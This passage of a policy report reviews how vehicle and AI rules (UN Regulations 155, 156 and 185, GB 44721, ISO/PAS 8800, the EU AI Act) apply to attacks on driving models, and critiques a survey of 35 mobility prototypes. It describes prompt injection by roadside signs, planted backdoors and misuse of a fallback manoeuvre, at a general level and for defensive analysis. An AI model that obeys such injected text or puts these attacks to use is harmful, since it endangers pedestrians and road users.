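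Hockstad, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *Policy Analysis and Guidance to Support Secure Transportation Cyber-Physical Systems*, a study funded partly by the Department of Transportation, that no single federal law governs cybersecurity in transport. They describe state laws as fragmented and say policymakers have relied mainly on lawsuits after a breach. A federal rule issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025 does affect where models come from. It bans automated driving software with certain links to China or Russia, beginning with model year 2027. The ban may reduce the risk of a planted backdoor, but it does not address attacks that use roadside signs to mislead a model.

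China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Separate mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new types since January 2026.

GB 44721 requires Level 3 cars to have a fallback manoeuvre. If the driver does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can switch automated driving back on only after restarting the powertrain. This restart rule is a sensible precaution after a fault, but it also lets an attacker who can trigger the manoeuvre disable automated driving until the next restart.

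### ISO/PAS 8800 and prompt injection

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by covering how engineers derive safety requirements for a trained model, choose and check its data, analyse its errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers monitoring after release. For the example car, a team might have to show that its training images include enough crossings at dusk in the rain, and that the VLM recognises pedestrians in those conditions as reliably as the vehicle's safety goal requires.

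The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less international agreement than a full standard needs. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. It focuses mainly on errors and limitations of AI components rather than on attackers, so a carmaker also needs ISO/SAE 21434.

None of the laws and standards discussed here appears to name prompt injection, although several can be applied to it.

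| Text | What it covers | How it applies to a malicious roadside sign |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A list of cyber threats, plus any other relevant risk | The manufacturer should assess the sign as another relevant risk |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | It governs the release of a repaired model |
| UN Regulation 185 | The whole driving task, with any technology | The car must still drive as safely as a careful human |
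| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model err | It covers the attack, but does not directly bind carmakers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and limitations of AI components | It helps with accidental misreadings of signs |

The human benchmark in Regulation 185 is the strongest argument for applying vehicle law to the sign. A careful driver who saw a poster with the word "proceed" would still stop for a pedestrian. A car that drove on would fall short of that benchmark, whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. Burbano and colleagues have published a working method for making such signs, so a manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that it has to consider only reasonably foreseeable situations.

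General wording keeps a rule from quickly going out of date as attacks change, and CLEPA praises the new UN framework as technology-neutral. But under Regulation 155, an assessor could check every listed threat, such as forged messages and tampered updates, without requiring a test that puts text in the camera's view. The UN could fix this by adding indirect prompt injection as an example in guidance, without changing the regulation.

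### A survey of 35 prototypes

In a September 2026 survey, Conti, Perinello and Salviati measured how far published research meets the AI Act. They searched one database, Web of Science, for work that combined mobility with language models or related AI. The search returned 125 results, and they kept 35 papers after removing duplicates, reviews and papers outside their scope.

Only two of the 35 included security measures. One protected the security and integrity of its data, and the other blocked invalid or harmful prompts. Five more discussed security but included no measures to address it. Six included measures to improve reliability, such as checking the model's output.

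Conti and colleagues scored each paper on eight requirements. A score of 1 means the requirement was not mentioned, 2 that it was identified, 3 that a one-off assessment was done, 4 that a structured measure was planned or implemented, and 5 that the measure was fully integrated into development.

| Requirement | Mean score | Whom the legal duty binds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy metrics | 3.03 | Providers of high-risk systems |
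| Robustness and adversarial resilience | 1.57 | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Adversarial testing of the model | 1.11 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Attack testing of the whole system | 1.09 | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Measures against systemic risks | 1.06 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
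| Marking of AI-generated content | 1.03 | Providers of generative AI systems |
| Summary of training data | 1.00 | Developers of general-purpose models |

The mean score of 1.09 for attack testing is close to the lowest possible score, which is 1. Of the 35 papers, 33 scored 1, one scored 2 and one scored 3. Small differences in scoring would not change the finding that these researchers measured accuracy far more often than resistance to attack.

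The low scores may not show a failure to comply with the law. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so academic prototypes usually do not have to meet these requirements. Only three of the eight requirements are duties for high-risk systems. The others apply to developers of general-purpose models or providers of generative AI. A university group that uses GPT-3.5 to analyse traffic, for example, does not have to publish a summary of OpenAI's training data. The survey by Conti and colleagues also does not score logging and human oversight, two of the four duties that matter most to a control centre, because they regard them as matters for commercial deployment.

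The sample is also narrow. The search terms included "traffic management" and "smart city" but not "autonomous driving" or "vision-language model". Most of the papers are about forecasting traffic, predicting where people will go, or managing signals and fleets. At least two used no language model, relying on older kinds of neural network. The survey missed the studies of roadside signs and adversarial patches described earlier, so it is not evidence that researchers neglect the security of driving models. A score of 1 is not alarming for some of the prototypes the survey covered, because a tool that forecasts demand for electric-car charging needs less attack testing than one that controls a junction.

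Conti and colleagues wrote that the Act would apply fully by August 2026, with an extension to August 2027 for AI built into high-risk mobility products, but the Omnibus changed these dates shortly before their survey appeared. Conti and colleagues also describe mobility in general as a high-risk sector. However, the Act's duties for traffic management cover only safety components, and most of its duties for high-risk systems do not bind carmakers directly.

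### Priorities or feasibility

Conti and colleagues conclude that researchers' priorities, not technical limits, hold security back. Their main evidence is that a few papers reached the top score of 5, which they take as proof that compliance is possible.

Their own figures do not support this well. They give a maximum of 5 for attack testing, where no paper scored above 3, and for training-data summaries, where every paper scored 1. The 5 may be the top of the scale. Based on the published averages, at most two papers can have scored a 5 on anything, and both could have received it for accuracy instead of resistance to attack.

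Much of the remaining evidence comes from one prototype, a Llama 3 system for dispatching vehicles. Across the three requirements on vulnerability, the 35 papers scored a total of 12 points above the minimum, and this prototype accounts for 8 of them. It shows that a research team can include security work in a transport project. But the scores only measure whether a paper included a defence, so a team could score 4 with a filter that an attacker can easily bypass.

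Testing for attacks is often practical, as the patch experiments by Fernandez and colleagues showed. Thirteen of the 35 papers in the survey came with public code, so other groups could attack those systems without rebuilding them. Logging, capacity limits and a restricted set of outputs don't require a scientific breakthrough. When a traffic study omits attack testing and all of these measures, the researchers' priorities are a plausible explanation, along with limited budgets and journals that reward better performance.

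Other protections are limited by feasibility, and giving security top priority would not by itself remove the limits of formal verification and certified patch defences described earlier. The AI Act partly allows for this, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, not complete resistance to attack.

A useful next study would measure how well the affordable protections work. Wei and colleagues already have a simulated junction and an LLM that reads incident reports. They could add false reports to some runs, then compare the queues with and without a rule requiring a detector to confirm each report. This would cost little more than the original experiment and give traffic authorities evidence they could use in the testing that Article 9 requires.
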